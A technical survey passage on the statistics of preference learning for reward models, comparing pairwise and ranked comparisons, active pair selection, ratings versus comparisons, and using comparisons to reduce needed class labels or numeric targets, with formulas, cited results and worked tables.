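A dataset for training a language model does not meet the conditions for these results. Labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate part of the graph. The 33,000 prompts whose answers labellers ranked for InstructGPT form 33,000 unconnected parts. The trained model will also produce answers that nobody has compared. A reward model deals with both problems by computing rewards from features that different answers share.

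Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest version. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the features are the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer. Only the weights θ are unknown. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they prove that with 95 per cent probability the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

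√[ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ] ≤ C √[ (d + 3) / (γ² n) ],

where C is a constant and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap allowed. To form Σ, take the difference between the two outputs' features in each comparison, multiply this vector by its own transpose, and average over the data. The left-hand side is then the typical error in the reward gap across the compared pairs. Squaring both sides gives d/n again, with d now the number of features instead of the number of outputs. If every output has one feature of its own, Σ becomes a matrix that describes the comparison graph, and the bound reduces to the setting of Shah and colleagues.

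The number of possible outputs no longer matters, but it is unclear what value to use for d, the number of features. The last hidden layer of a mid-sized language model may have 4,096 numbers. When rewards are nearly equal, a typical gap error of 0.2 would require 100 comparisons per feature, or about 410,000 in total. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If 100 dimensions were enough, only 10,000 comparisons would be needed. The number of parameters in the network is an even worse guide to how many comparisons are needed. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a network with 5.9 million parameters that classified new images well after other researchers trained it on comparisons among just 80 images. The analysis also holds the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

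Bottlenecks are harder to see in models with features. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, no number of pairs would reveal how much people care about length, even if the answers varied in every other way. The matrix Σ would be zero in the direction of length, so the bound would not limit errors in that direction. Such a gap becomes serious when training changes the policy in a direction that the comparisons did not cover, which the section on getting a good policy discusses.

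Comparisons that share an output aren't independent, because an unusual output affects every comparison in which it appears. Earlier guarantees didn't account for this dependence, so they held only if each item appeared in a single pair. Kadıoğlu and colleagues allow items to be reused. They study N items with random features, drawing pairs at random from among them, and show that a simple averaging estimator reaches an accuracy of ε with about d/ε² items and dN/ε² comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors.

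That is many more comparisons than the d/ε² implied by the bound of Zhu and colleagues, but the two results apply to different problems. Zhu and colleagues take the compared pairs as given and measure the error on those pairs, while Kadıoğlu and colleagues treat the items as a random sample and measure the error in the weights. The larger number is sufficient for one particular estimator, but without a matching lower bound, we can't tell how much of the extra factor of N is necessary and how much comes from the method of proof.

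### Rankings of several outputs

Labellers can also choose the best of several outputs or rank them all. Shah and colleagues extend their bounds to a choice among m outputs and find the same rates, d/n and d²/n, with constants that depend on m. They treat m as small because people struggle to compare many things at once, and cite a recommendation of at most seven options.

The size of the constant is easy to work out for nearly equal rewards under the Plackett-Luce model. This extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by assuming that a person picks the best output, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Choosing the best of m outputs then carries as much Fisher information about the rewards as 2(m − 1)/m separate comparisons. For four outputs that is 1.5, and however many outputs the labeller looks through, it never reaches 2. A full ranking of K outputs is worth

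2(K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

separate comparisons. A ranking of four outputs is worth 3.8 comparisons, although it contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine is worth 12.3, although it contains 36.

Zhu and colleagues compare OpenAI's approach for InstructGPT, which split each ranking into pairs, with fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings. Both methods achieve the d/n rate, where n is the number of rankings, not pairs, but the whole-ranking method is more precise with enough data. Simulations with rankings of four and nine outputs showed the same advantage, which was larger for nine. Splitting allows a simpler loss function and reduces the information only modestly. According to the formulas, the loss when rewards are nearly equal is about 6 per cent for four outputs and 12 per cent for nine.

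The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for the whole-ranking method has an extra factor of K² compared with their bound for split pairs. They attribute this factor to a loose analysis, so the whole-ranking method can still be more accurate despite its weaker guarantee.

### Choosing pairs as the answers arrive

So far, except in the sorting example, the developer has fixed the pairs and the number of labels in advance. Even on a single pair, the developer can save labels by using the answers to decide when to stop. Suppose the developer keeps asking until one output leads by 15 choices. With a 55–45 split, this rule picks the less popular output about 5 per cent of the time, as does a majority vote over 270 labels, but it needs only 136 labels on average. With a 75–25 split it needs about 30, and the developer doesn't have to know beforehand which pairs are easy.

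Adaptive methods save more comparisons when the outputs have some structure. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each item has a position in a d-dimensional space and that people prefer whichever item is closer to some ideal point. This leaves far fewer possible rankings, and Kadıoğlu and colleagues report that the method needs on the order of d log² N comparisons. For a thousand items in five dimensions, this is about 500, compared with about 10,000 for N log N, ignoring constant factors. Other methods make weaker assumptions. *Learning from Human Feedback*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes an adaptive ranking algorithm that doesn't assume people become more accurate as the difference in quality widens. The algorithm is provably optimal and needs fewer queries than some that do make that assumption.

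Xing proves a version of Fano's inequality in which each pair may depend on all the earlier answers. The limit still depends on the total information in the labels, so the bounds of 22 and 116 comparisons for ten outputs also hold for adaptive methods. When rewards are nearly equal, every label already has close to the maximum Fisher information of 0.25, so choosing pairs adaptively gains little. It helps more when quality varies widely, because most random pairs then have a predictable winner. A pair that splits 99–1 has about a twenty-fifth of the Fisher information of an evenly split pair.

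Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items of widely varying quality. Their method is based on Swiss chess tournaments, where players with similar scores meet in each round, and it gives priority to pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, so the method used about 86 per cent fewer. The items had no text or features, and the same 100 returned in every round. A language model's training data instead contain a few answers to each of many prompts, so a tournament would have few pairs to choose from for each prompt.

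For that kind of data, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing answers whose feature difference v is poorly covered so far. Their rule is to choose the pair with the largest vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v, where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. In the earlier example, this would mean comparing two answers of different lengths. The rule is part of optimal experimental design, where a common goal, called D-optimality, is to shrink the volume of uncertainty about the weights.

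*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests a new selection rule against a D-optimal design and other baselines on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Reward models trained on each method's selected pairs picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models scored the picks. The new rule beat selective sampling by the widest margin and the D-optimal design by a smaller one, which suggests that the classical theory is still competitive on real text.

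### What selection saves in language-model training

Several groups have chosen which pairs to compare while training language models, with very different results. In an early success, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used double Thompson sampling, which picks each of the two answers with a probability equal to its chance of being the best available. The method needs an estimate of its own uncertainty, which came from an epistemic neural network, a network designed to represent how unsure its predictions are. It reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive data collection. The researchers trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed.

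In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma on up to 200,000 prompts. Their algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, and the algorithm uses the estimated uncertainty about their rewards to choose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency. The team puts the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold.

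Pair selection can't be credited with all of that tenfold gain. The standard method collected every comparison on answers from the starting policy, while the new one always compared answers from the latest policy, and the team also changed the training rule to stop performance from collapsing. The thousandfold gain at a million labels mentioned in the abstract is an extrapolation beyond the data. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final results. The simulator generated choices from the Bradley-Terry model, so the learner's assumption about noise was exactly right.

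*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs under the same labelling budget. Both used online DPO, in which the current policy writes the answers. One method drew pairs at random. The other selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. On models with up to seven billion parameters, selection barely improved how often a judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point, compared with random choice. With GPT-5-mini as the judge for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, selection did worse than random choice. It also made each cycle of querying and updating about 20 times slower.

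Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of selecting pairs rather than choosing them at random. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes severely damaged the model's general abilities. With one judge, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while the average hardly changed with selected pairs. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

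These findings are compatible with the DeepMind result. Random selection in Oh and colleagues' experiment already used fresh answers from the current policy, an advantage the standard method at DeepMind lacked. The rule they tested, which selects the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, is also odd in light of this section, because if the implied rewards are accurate, the labels for those pairs are the easiest to predict and therefore the least informative. The experiment is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against rules that select pairs whose rewards are uncertain. Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one method of selection.

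Simulated labellers leave out the difficulty people have with some comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative queries in theory may be the hardest for people to answer, and that some selection rules produce unnatural comparisons, such as a very bad option against an irrelevant one. A rule that looks for even splits may also keep selecting pairs with hidden flaws. Xing points out that selecting such pairs helps only if it also makes labellers pay more attention to them.

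Hard pairs also take longer to judge. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took more than 50% longer on ties than on the clearest pairs. A selection rule that halved the number of labels by replacing the clearest pairs with ties would have saved only about a fifth of the labellers' time.

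## Are comparisons more efficient than ratings?

Comparisons are sometimes more efficient than ratings, because people finish them sooner and often make them more accurately. If people made the same errors in both tasks, ratings would usually be more informative, because a comparison leaves out the size of the difference. Leaving it out loses 36 per cent of the information about the reward gap when two outputs are about equally good, and far more when one is clearly better.

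### The argument for ratings

Suppose a labeller gives the Ramaphosa answer a 6 and the Zuma answer a 1. A developer can tell from those ratings which answer the labeller prefers, but cannot recover the ratings from the preference alone. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data. Any method that learns from comparisons could also learn from ratings by first converting them to comparisons, so ratings seem bound to do at least as well.

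The theorem does apply when a developer calculates comparisons from ratings, so those comparisons can't hold more information than the ratings did. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) do this in *When Less Is More*, subtracting one answer's rating from another's in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from several language models.

Shah and colleagues point out that the argument for ratings assumes the same errors in direct comparisons as in comparisons calculated from ratings. That may not hold, because a person can judge which of two answers is better without rating each one and subtracting. For example, someone can see at a glance which of two circles is larger and still be far off in estimating how much of a box each one fills.

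### The cost of keeping only the sign

The Thurstone model, with its Gaussian error of standard deviation s, shows what the missing size is worth when the errors are the same. If the judge reports the perceived gap as a number, its Fisher information about the true gap Δ is 1/s². If the judge reports only the sign, the probability of choosing A is Φ(Δ/s). The Fisher information of a two-way answer is the squared slope of its probability p, divided by p(1 − p), which here gives

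I(Δ) = φ(t)² / ( s² Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)) ), where t = Δ/s

and φ is the height of the normal curve. Dividing by 1/s² leaves the fraction of the information that the sign keeps:

φ(t)² / ( Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)) ).

At a tie, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and Φ(0)(1 − Φ(0)) is 1/4, so the fraction is 2/π, or about 64 per cent.

| Gap, in standard deviations of the error | Better output chosen | Information the sign keeps | Comparisons that match 100 numerical differences |
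|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 58% | 172 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | about 6,860 |

People usually rate outputs one at a time, so a fair test sets n comparisons against n single ratings. Suppose each rating's error has standard deviation s_r and the ratings are spread evenly over d outputs. Each output then gets n/d ratings, so the estimated gap between any two outputs has variance 2s_r²d/n. If the outputs are nearly equal and the n comparisons are spread over all pairs, the variance is (π/2)s²(d − 1)/n.

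If a comparison has the same error as subtracting two ratings, then s² = 2s_r² and the second variance becomes πs_r²(d − 1)/n. With two outputs, comparisons then need 21 per cent fewer answers than ratings do, because one comparison replaces two ratings. With three or more outputs, ratings need fewer answers, and with many outputs comparisons need about 57 per cent more. The two-output case matters because preference datasets often hold just two outputs per prompt, though a labeller has to read both either way.

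For many outputs of similar quality, comparisons and ratings are equally efficient when s = 1.13s_r. The difference between two ratings has an error of 1.41s_r, so comparisons are more efficient only if they reduce that error by more than 20 per cent.

When the gap is wide, a smaller error can make comparisons less useful. For a fixed gap Δ, the information in the sign peaks at about 0.61/Δ², when the error is roughly 0.63 times the gap. If the error is smaller, the comparison comes out wrong too rarely to show how large the gap is. Ratings don't have this problem, so choosing between the two depends on the reward range as well as on the errors.

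### Why the number of outputs drops out

Shah and colleagues prove a more general result with the minimax rates described earlier. They assume Gaussian errors in both tasks and an even spread of n answers. For ratings, the average for each output has a variance of s_r²d/n, so the squared errors of all d rewards add up to

s_r² d²/n.

For comparisons, the best possible total lies between two constants times s²d²/n, where the constants depend only on s and the reward range. The factor d²/n is the same for both formats, so which one does better depends on the two error levels and the reward range, not on the number of outputs or answers, provided there are enough answers.

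The published statement of this result, Proposition 5, has d/n where it should have d²/n. The mistake is also in the journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2016). The total error is d²/n, as in Shah and colleagues' own Theorem 2. The error per output is d/n, as in an earlier version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). Since the mistake affects ratings and comparisons alike, the conclusion stands.

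The 2014 version gives explicit constants, but they are too loose to guide a decision. Even in the most favourable case, when the reward range is close to zero, the bounds place the error per output between 0.0002 and 80 times s²d/n. They guarantee that comparisons give the smaller error only if s is less than about a ninth of s_r, and that ratings do only if s is more than 70 times s_r. The direct calculation above puts the crossing point at s = 1.13 s_r. If the largest gap is two standard deviations of the error, the upper constant rises from 80 to about 10,000, although the sign still keeps 13 per cent of the information at that gap.

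### Seven tasks with real workers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including the tag-line experiment mentioned earlier, to find out whether people make the same errors when giving numbers as when comparing. Each experiment had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of the two tasks. The team converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting a tie as half an error. The table shows the figures from the journal version.

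| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, calculated from ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
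| Quality of tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed. Direct comparisons had lower error in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all seven. The results for circles and piano notes are strong evidence against the assumption of equal errors. The evidence from spelling and tag-lines is weak, because the two methods differed by only two percentage points in each task, with about 50 workers per method. The times are for a whole set of questions, and since one comparison covers two items, they don't show how long a single answer took.

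Comparisons can have a lower error rate than ratings and still tell us less about the rewards. If every pair of circles had the same gap, an error rate of 17 per cent for ratings would mean that the gap was 0.95 standard deviations of the error in a rating difference. An error rate of 6 per cent for direct comparisons would mean that it was 1.55 standard deviations of the error in a comparison, so comparing reduced the error by 39 per cent. But a comparison records only the sign of the difference, which at a gap that wide keeps just 25 per cent of the information about the gap's size. A direct comparison would therefore tell us about two-thirds as much about that size as the difference between two ratings. For piano notes, where mistakes were more common, the same calculation gives comparisons 13 per cent more information than ratings. These figures are rough because real gaps vary, but they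 show that ratings can be better for estimating rewards even in the task where comparisons were most accurate.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the underlying quantities in three of the tasks. They drew five workers from each group, fitted a Thurstone model to the comparisons and a Gaussian model to the ratings, and repeated this 100 times. For the number of spelling mistakes, the average squared error was 0.350 with ratings and 0.358 with comparisons, a difference well within the variation between runs. Comparisons had a lower error on piano notes (0.444, against 0.508 for ratings) and a much lower one on distances (0.168 against 0.330). They also ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. In the 2014 version, the team rescaled both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error, so the lack of units in comparisons did not count against them.

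The result for distances needs caution. The ratings there had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the truth, so about 46 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order, the same as the error rate for distance ratings in the 2014 version. The journal version lowers that error rate to 20 per cent but keeps the estimation results unchanged, and it is hard to see how averaging five workers' ratings could have made the ordering so much worse. In the 2014 version, comparisons also had a lower error rate than ratings on tag-lines (29 per cent against 31), so the one exception among the seven tasks is uncertain too.

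The team advises collecting a few comparisons and a few ratings on questions whose answers are known, measuring the errors in each, and then choosing between the two methods. Developers can do that for arithmetic or factual questions, but most judgements about style or helpfulness have no correct rewards to measure against.

### Raters who use the scale differently

A rating also depends on how the rater uses the scale. Suppose each rater adds a personal constant to every score, and these constants have a standard deviation of b across raters. If one person rates both outputs, the constant cancels when we subtract the scores. If two people rate one output each, the variance of the difference rises from 2s_r² to 2s_r² + 2b². When b equals s_r, that doubles the number of ratings needed. A comparison comes from one person, so these constants don't affect it.

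Correcting the scores afterwards is difficult because people's scores differ by more than a constant. One reviewer's 0.2 may correspond to another's 0.1, and the first reviewer's 0.3 to the second's 0.9. John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried to normalise reviewers' scores that year and generally found that it did harm. Many researchers concluded that only the order of each person's scores is worth using.

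Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this goes too far. Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, chosen at random. Each reviewer turns true quality into a score through an unknown rule, which can be anything as long as better items get higher scores. The order of each reviewer's scores is useless here, because each gives only one. Yet the scores still contain information. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with probability

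½ + ½ w(difference between the scores),

where w is any increasing function that starts at or above 0 and stays below 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). This rule is right more than half the time, whatever the reviewers' scales.

For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the order is right and the difference is 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so the order is wrong and the difference is 0.4. The two assignments are equally likely, and the difference is always larger when the order is right. Trusting large differences more than small ones therefore raises the success rate above 50 per cent, to 54 per cent in this case. Wang and Shah also prove that the random element is necessary, because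 no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales.

The result refutes the claim that only rankings matter, but it doesn't show that ratings beat comparisons. In the same setting, one reviewer who saw both items would order them correctly every time. The result also doesn't guarantee an advantage of any particular size, since some pairs of scales bring the success rate as close to 50 per cent as we like. Wang and Shah are concerned with peer review and laboratory tests in which people take their time, and they exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where a person's scores may contradict their own rankings. Preference labelling falls somewhere between these two kinds of task.

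### Does it help to ask how much better?

A graded comparison seems to combine the advantages of both formats, since one person sees both outputs and also reports a strength. Xu and colleagues argue that the strength can make a ranking worse. In their model, the answer is a number k, such as 2 for "A is much better", 1 for "A is slightly better", and −1 and −2 for the same judgements in favour of B. Its probability is

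P(k) ∝ exp( h(sign(k) × Δ) + ψ(k) ),

where h increases with the reward gap and ψ sets how common each strength is, regardless of direction. They compare two ways of scoring an output. The first adds up the graded answers, and the second counts each answer as +1 or −1. They prove that with enough comparisons, the simple count makes fewer ranking errors.

If "slightly" and "much" are equally common and the outputs are close in quality, adding up the grades needs about 11 per cent more comparisons than counting. In one of the team's simulations, which had four strengths and more variation among them, it needs 28 per cent more.

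The proof makes the strong assumption that ψ doesn't involve Δ, so once we know an answer's direction, its strength tells us nothing about the reward gap. "Much better" would be just as common among correct choices between near-equal responses as among correct choices between a brilliant response and a useless one. Strength is then noise, and adding it to a score can only hurt. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same model would ignore the strengths and do no worse than the count. By the data-processing inequality, graded answers can't contain less information than their signs alone. The theorem therefore shows a problem with one way of using graded comparisons, but gives no reason to avoid collecting them.

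Xu and colleagues support their model with winning margins in basketball, differences between film ratings, and the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. In all three datasets, large differences are rarer than small ones. But the same pattern would appear if strength followed the reward gap closely and most gaps were small. In basketball, the assumption would mean that a heavy favourite, when it wins, wins by no more than a team only slightly better than its opponent.

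Data on language-model answers also count against the assumption. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people confirmed slight preferences less often than preferences in general. If strength were unrelated to the gap, slight preferences would be as repeatable as strong ones. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive. *ResponseRank* provides stronger support, because using a measure of strength reduced the number of pairs needed, although that measure was agreement among several annotators rather than a grade from one person.

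*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which the strength of an answer does depend on the gap. The probability of an answer r is proportional to f(r) exp(rΔ), where Δ is the gap, so a wider gap makes strong answers more likely. The table shows how much information about the gap remains if a developer keeps only the direction of each answer, assuming that the four answers −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely when the gap is zero.

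| Gap Δ | Better output chosen | Information that the direction keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 85% |
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 17% |

Under this model, grades add little information for close pairs but a lot for lopsided ones, where plain comparisons reveal least about the size of the gap. Whether this holds in practice depends on how consistently people use words such as "slightly", and grades bring back some of the problem that people use rating scales differently.

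Having people report the size of each gap as a number doesn't make up for a poor choice of pairs. Shah and colleagues show that the error still depends on how well the comparison graph connects the outputs. They conjectured that the error from plain comparisons depends on the graph in the same way. Lee and Courtade proved half of this in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, showing that no method can do better than the conjectured rate.

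### Collecting both

Fageot and colleagues report that most published findings favour comparisons, but they argue for using both kinds of data. Ratings are quick to give and useful for sorting a large collection, but many of the best items end up tied at the top score. Comparisons can separate these items, but they require a person to keep two items in mind, which is demanding when the items are long texts or videos. This may shrink the time advantage that comparisons had when workers judged circles and photographs.

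One method treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose reward is a threshold. A positive rating means the item beat the threshold, which the method also estimates. Ratings and comparisons then enter a single loss function, which has exactly one minimum. For a fixed budget, a mixture gave more accurate results than either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. The basic model uses the same threshold for every rater, so it doesn't account for some people being stricter than others.

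## Can comparisons replace class labels or numeric targets?

Comparisons can replace most class labels and numeric targets, but usually not all of them. They put items in order, which is often the larger part of learning to classify items or predict a number. The order doesn't show where one class ends and the next begins. It also doesn't show how far apart the items are, unless we assume a particular model of noise. A few class labels or numbers can supply this information, and the theory gives a minimum for how many are needed.

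### Finding the cut in a sorted list

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs and wants to know which are acceptable. A labeller can say either whether a single output is acceptable or which of two outputs is more acceptable. Assume for now that every answer is correct and that every acceptable output ranks above every unacceptable one.

Sorting the outputs takes at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. The cut between the classes can then still be in any of 1,001 places, counting the two ends of the list, because its position doesn't affect the answer to any comparison. To find the cut, the developer asks for the class of the middle output. If it is acceptable, so is everything above it, and the search continues in the lower half. Each class label halves the possibilities, so 10 are enough. For m outputs the number is log₂(m + 1), rounded up.

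Without comparisons, the labeller might have to classify all 1,000 outputs. Sorting therefore saves 990 class labels but requires 8,530 comparisons, so it is worthwhile only if a class label costs more than about 8.6 times as much as a comparison.

*Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) points out that the task doesn't require a complete order. The developer could pick an output at random, ask for its class and compare the others with it. If it is acceptable, everything above it is too, and the developer repeats the step with the outputs below. When the cut is in the middle, this takes about 3,400 comparisons and 14 class labels on average, so for the method to break even, a class label has to cost only about 3.4 times as much as a comparison.

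The same paper proposes a different kind of comparison, in which the labeller says which of two items is harder to classify. The hardest item lies next to the cut. If every answer is correct, 999 of these comparisons would find the hardest of 1,000 outputs, and 999 ordinary comparisons against that output would classify the rest. The method works without class labels only because the labeller already has the cut in mind when answering.

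### Noisy answers

In practice the sorted list contains mistakes, and a single wrong class label early in a binary search can make the search continue in the wrong half of the list. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) handles both problems by working with groups of items. Its motivating examples come from materials science and medicine, where a class label may require an expensive experiment or an invasive test but an expert can easily compare two cases.

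Their algorithm first sorts the m items with Quicksort, using about m log m comparisons. It then cuts the sorted list into groups, each containing a fraction ε/2 of the items, where ε is the allowed error. If ε is 5 per cent, there are 40 groups, and the algorithm runs a binary search that visits at most six of them. At each step, it takes several class labels from one group and uses the majority to choose the direction of the search. Every item above the final group gets a positive label, every item below it gets a negative one, and the items in the final group get that group's majority label. A standard learning algorithm can then train on these labels as if people had supplied them all.

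The number of class labels per group depends on a noise parameter κ, which describes how many items are borderline. At κ = 1 there are none, since every class label is right with a probability clearly above one half. At κ = 2, the share of items whose probability of a positive label is within t of one half is proportional to t. This happens when the probability rises smoothly through one half as items improve. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

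(1/ε)^(2κ − 2)

class labels in total, however many items or features there are. At κ = 2 that is 1/ε². A method that uses only class labels needs at least d/ε² to learn a linear classifier with d features. With comparisons as well, the total number of questions falls to about 1/ε² + d if the items are well spread out. For 100 features and an allowed error of 10 per cent, this reduces 10,000 questions to 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

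### Why comparisons can't locate the cut

Theorem 10 of Xu and colleagues shows that no method can do much better on class labels, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The proof uses only two items. Suppose A is always acceptable and B is borderline, so that labellers call B acceptable either 51 or 49 per cent of the time. The correct class for B is the majority view, which differs between the two cases. But A is better than B in both, so comparing them can't help. The developer has to collect class labels for B, and by the earlier table for majority votes, it takes about 6,760 labels to distinguish 51–49 from 49–51 with a 5 per cent chance of error.

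In the general proof, B makes up a share 24ε of the data, so misclassifying it would exceed the allowed error. Its labels split ½ + ε^(κ − 1) to ½ − ε^(κ − 1), or the reverse. At κ = 2, an allowed error of 1 per cent gives the 51–49 split, and an allowed error of 2 per cent gives 52–48, for which about 1,690 labels are enough. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of class labels, which matches the factor (1/ε)^(2κ − 2) in the algorithm's label count. Comparisons remove the need for extra class labels when there are many features, but locating a cut on a line still requires class labels.

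A small share of wrong comparisons can also cause a much larger share of classification errors. Suppose that the 20 per cent of items nearest the cut are half positive and half negative, and that the comparisons leave them in an order unrelated to their class. Two items drawn at random then have only a 1 per cent chance of belonging to different classes and being in the wrong order. Yet any cut within this band misclassifies half of it, or 10 per cent of all items. Xu and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. If a share ν of random pairs is wrong in this way, the best cut can have an error of up to √ν. Guaranteeing 1 per cent error with a cut alone would therefore require at most one such mistake in 10,000 pairs.

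### When features make comparisons more powerful

The sorting used so far takes many comparisons, but far fewer may be needed if the classes have a simple shape. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) study points in a plane where a straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. A comparison shows which of two points lies further in the positive direction, measured at right angles to the line. With class labels alone, the worst arrangement of n points requires labels for essentially all of them, but when comparisons are also allowed, the number of questions grows only as log n.

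The saving comes from points whose class follows from the answers for others. Take four positive points, and let q be the one closest to the line. Seen from q, the other three lie in directions that don't approach the line, so they fit within a half-circle, and one direction must lie between the other two. Call the outer points p and r. The middle point is then q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), where a and b are zero or positive, and its score is

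f(q) + a[ f(p) − f(q) ] + b[ f(r) − f(q) ].

The class label of q shows that f(q) is positive, and comparisons show that neither bracketed term is negative. The middle point is therefore positive, and so is every other point between those two directions.

In each round, the algorithm draws 30 points at random, collects their class labels and uses at most 30 comparisons to find the positive and the negative point nearest the line. It then classifies every point whose class follows from these answers. Each round has at least a one-half chance of classifying at least half of the remaining points. For a million points, the algorithm therefore asks at most about 2,400 questions on average. For 1,000 points the limit is about 1,200, more than the 1,000 questions needed to ask for every label, so this guarantee is useful only for large collections.

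Kane and colleagues generalise the argument using the inference dimension, which is the smallest k such that, for any k points and any classifier of the given type, the class of at least one point can be inferred from the class labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for a cut on a line and 5 for a straight line in a plane. If k is finite, about k log k × log n questions are enough to classify n points. If it is infinite, reaching an error of ε can take a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, so the exponential saving is lost.

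In three dimensions, with a plane between the classes, the inference dimension is already infinite. Directions from q can spread out like the ribs of an umbrella, with none lying between the others. Any one of n such points could be an exception that can't be inferred from the answers about the rest, so in the worst case the number of questions is again proportional to n. Comparisons reduce the number of questions again if no point is too close to the boundary, or if each feature can take only a limited number of values. For linear rules on N yes-or-no features, roughly N² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to classify all 2^N possible items.

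These bad arrangements are also unusual. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that for many distributions of data, a random sample almost always contains a point whose class can be inferred from the other points, provided the sample is large enough relative to the number of dimensions.

This geometry depends on correct comparisons, and Kane and colleagues leave noisy ones as an open problem. A labeller choosing between scores of 1.001 and 1.0001 may well get it wrong. The algorithm has to find the points nearest the boundary, and one mistake there can make every label it infers from them wrong. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to some kinds of noise.

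### Predicting a number

Comparisons can also reduce the number of numeric targets, such as prices or ages, that a developer needs. In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) consider n ranked items, m of which also have a noisy number. Their method adjusts these numbers as little as possible so that they never fall as the rank rises. Each item without a number then takes the value of the nearest numbered item below it in the ranking. A new item takes the value of the ranked item whose features are most similar.

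If similar items have similar values and the ranking is perfect, the mean squared error is of the order of

m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d),

where d is the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate. Without a ranking, the best possible rate is m^(−2/(2 + d)). At d = 1 this is m^(−2/3), so the ranking reduces the need for numbers to that of a problem with one feature. The table shows what the formulas imply for a mean squared error of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

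| Features | Numbers needed without a ranking | Numbers needed with a ranking | Items to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 16 | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10¹⁶ |

The numbers in the last column still grow exponentially with the number of features. Comparisons remove this growth from the amount of expensive data needed, but the developer has to rank enough items for any new one to have a close neighbour among them. If a share ν of pairs is ranked in the wrong order, the upper bound on the error rises by about √ν, although the lower bound doesn't settle whether the error must rise that much.

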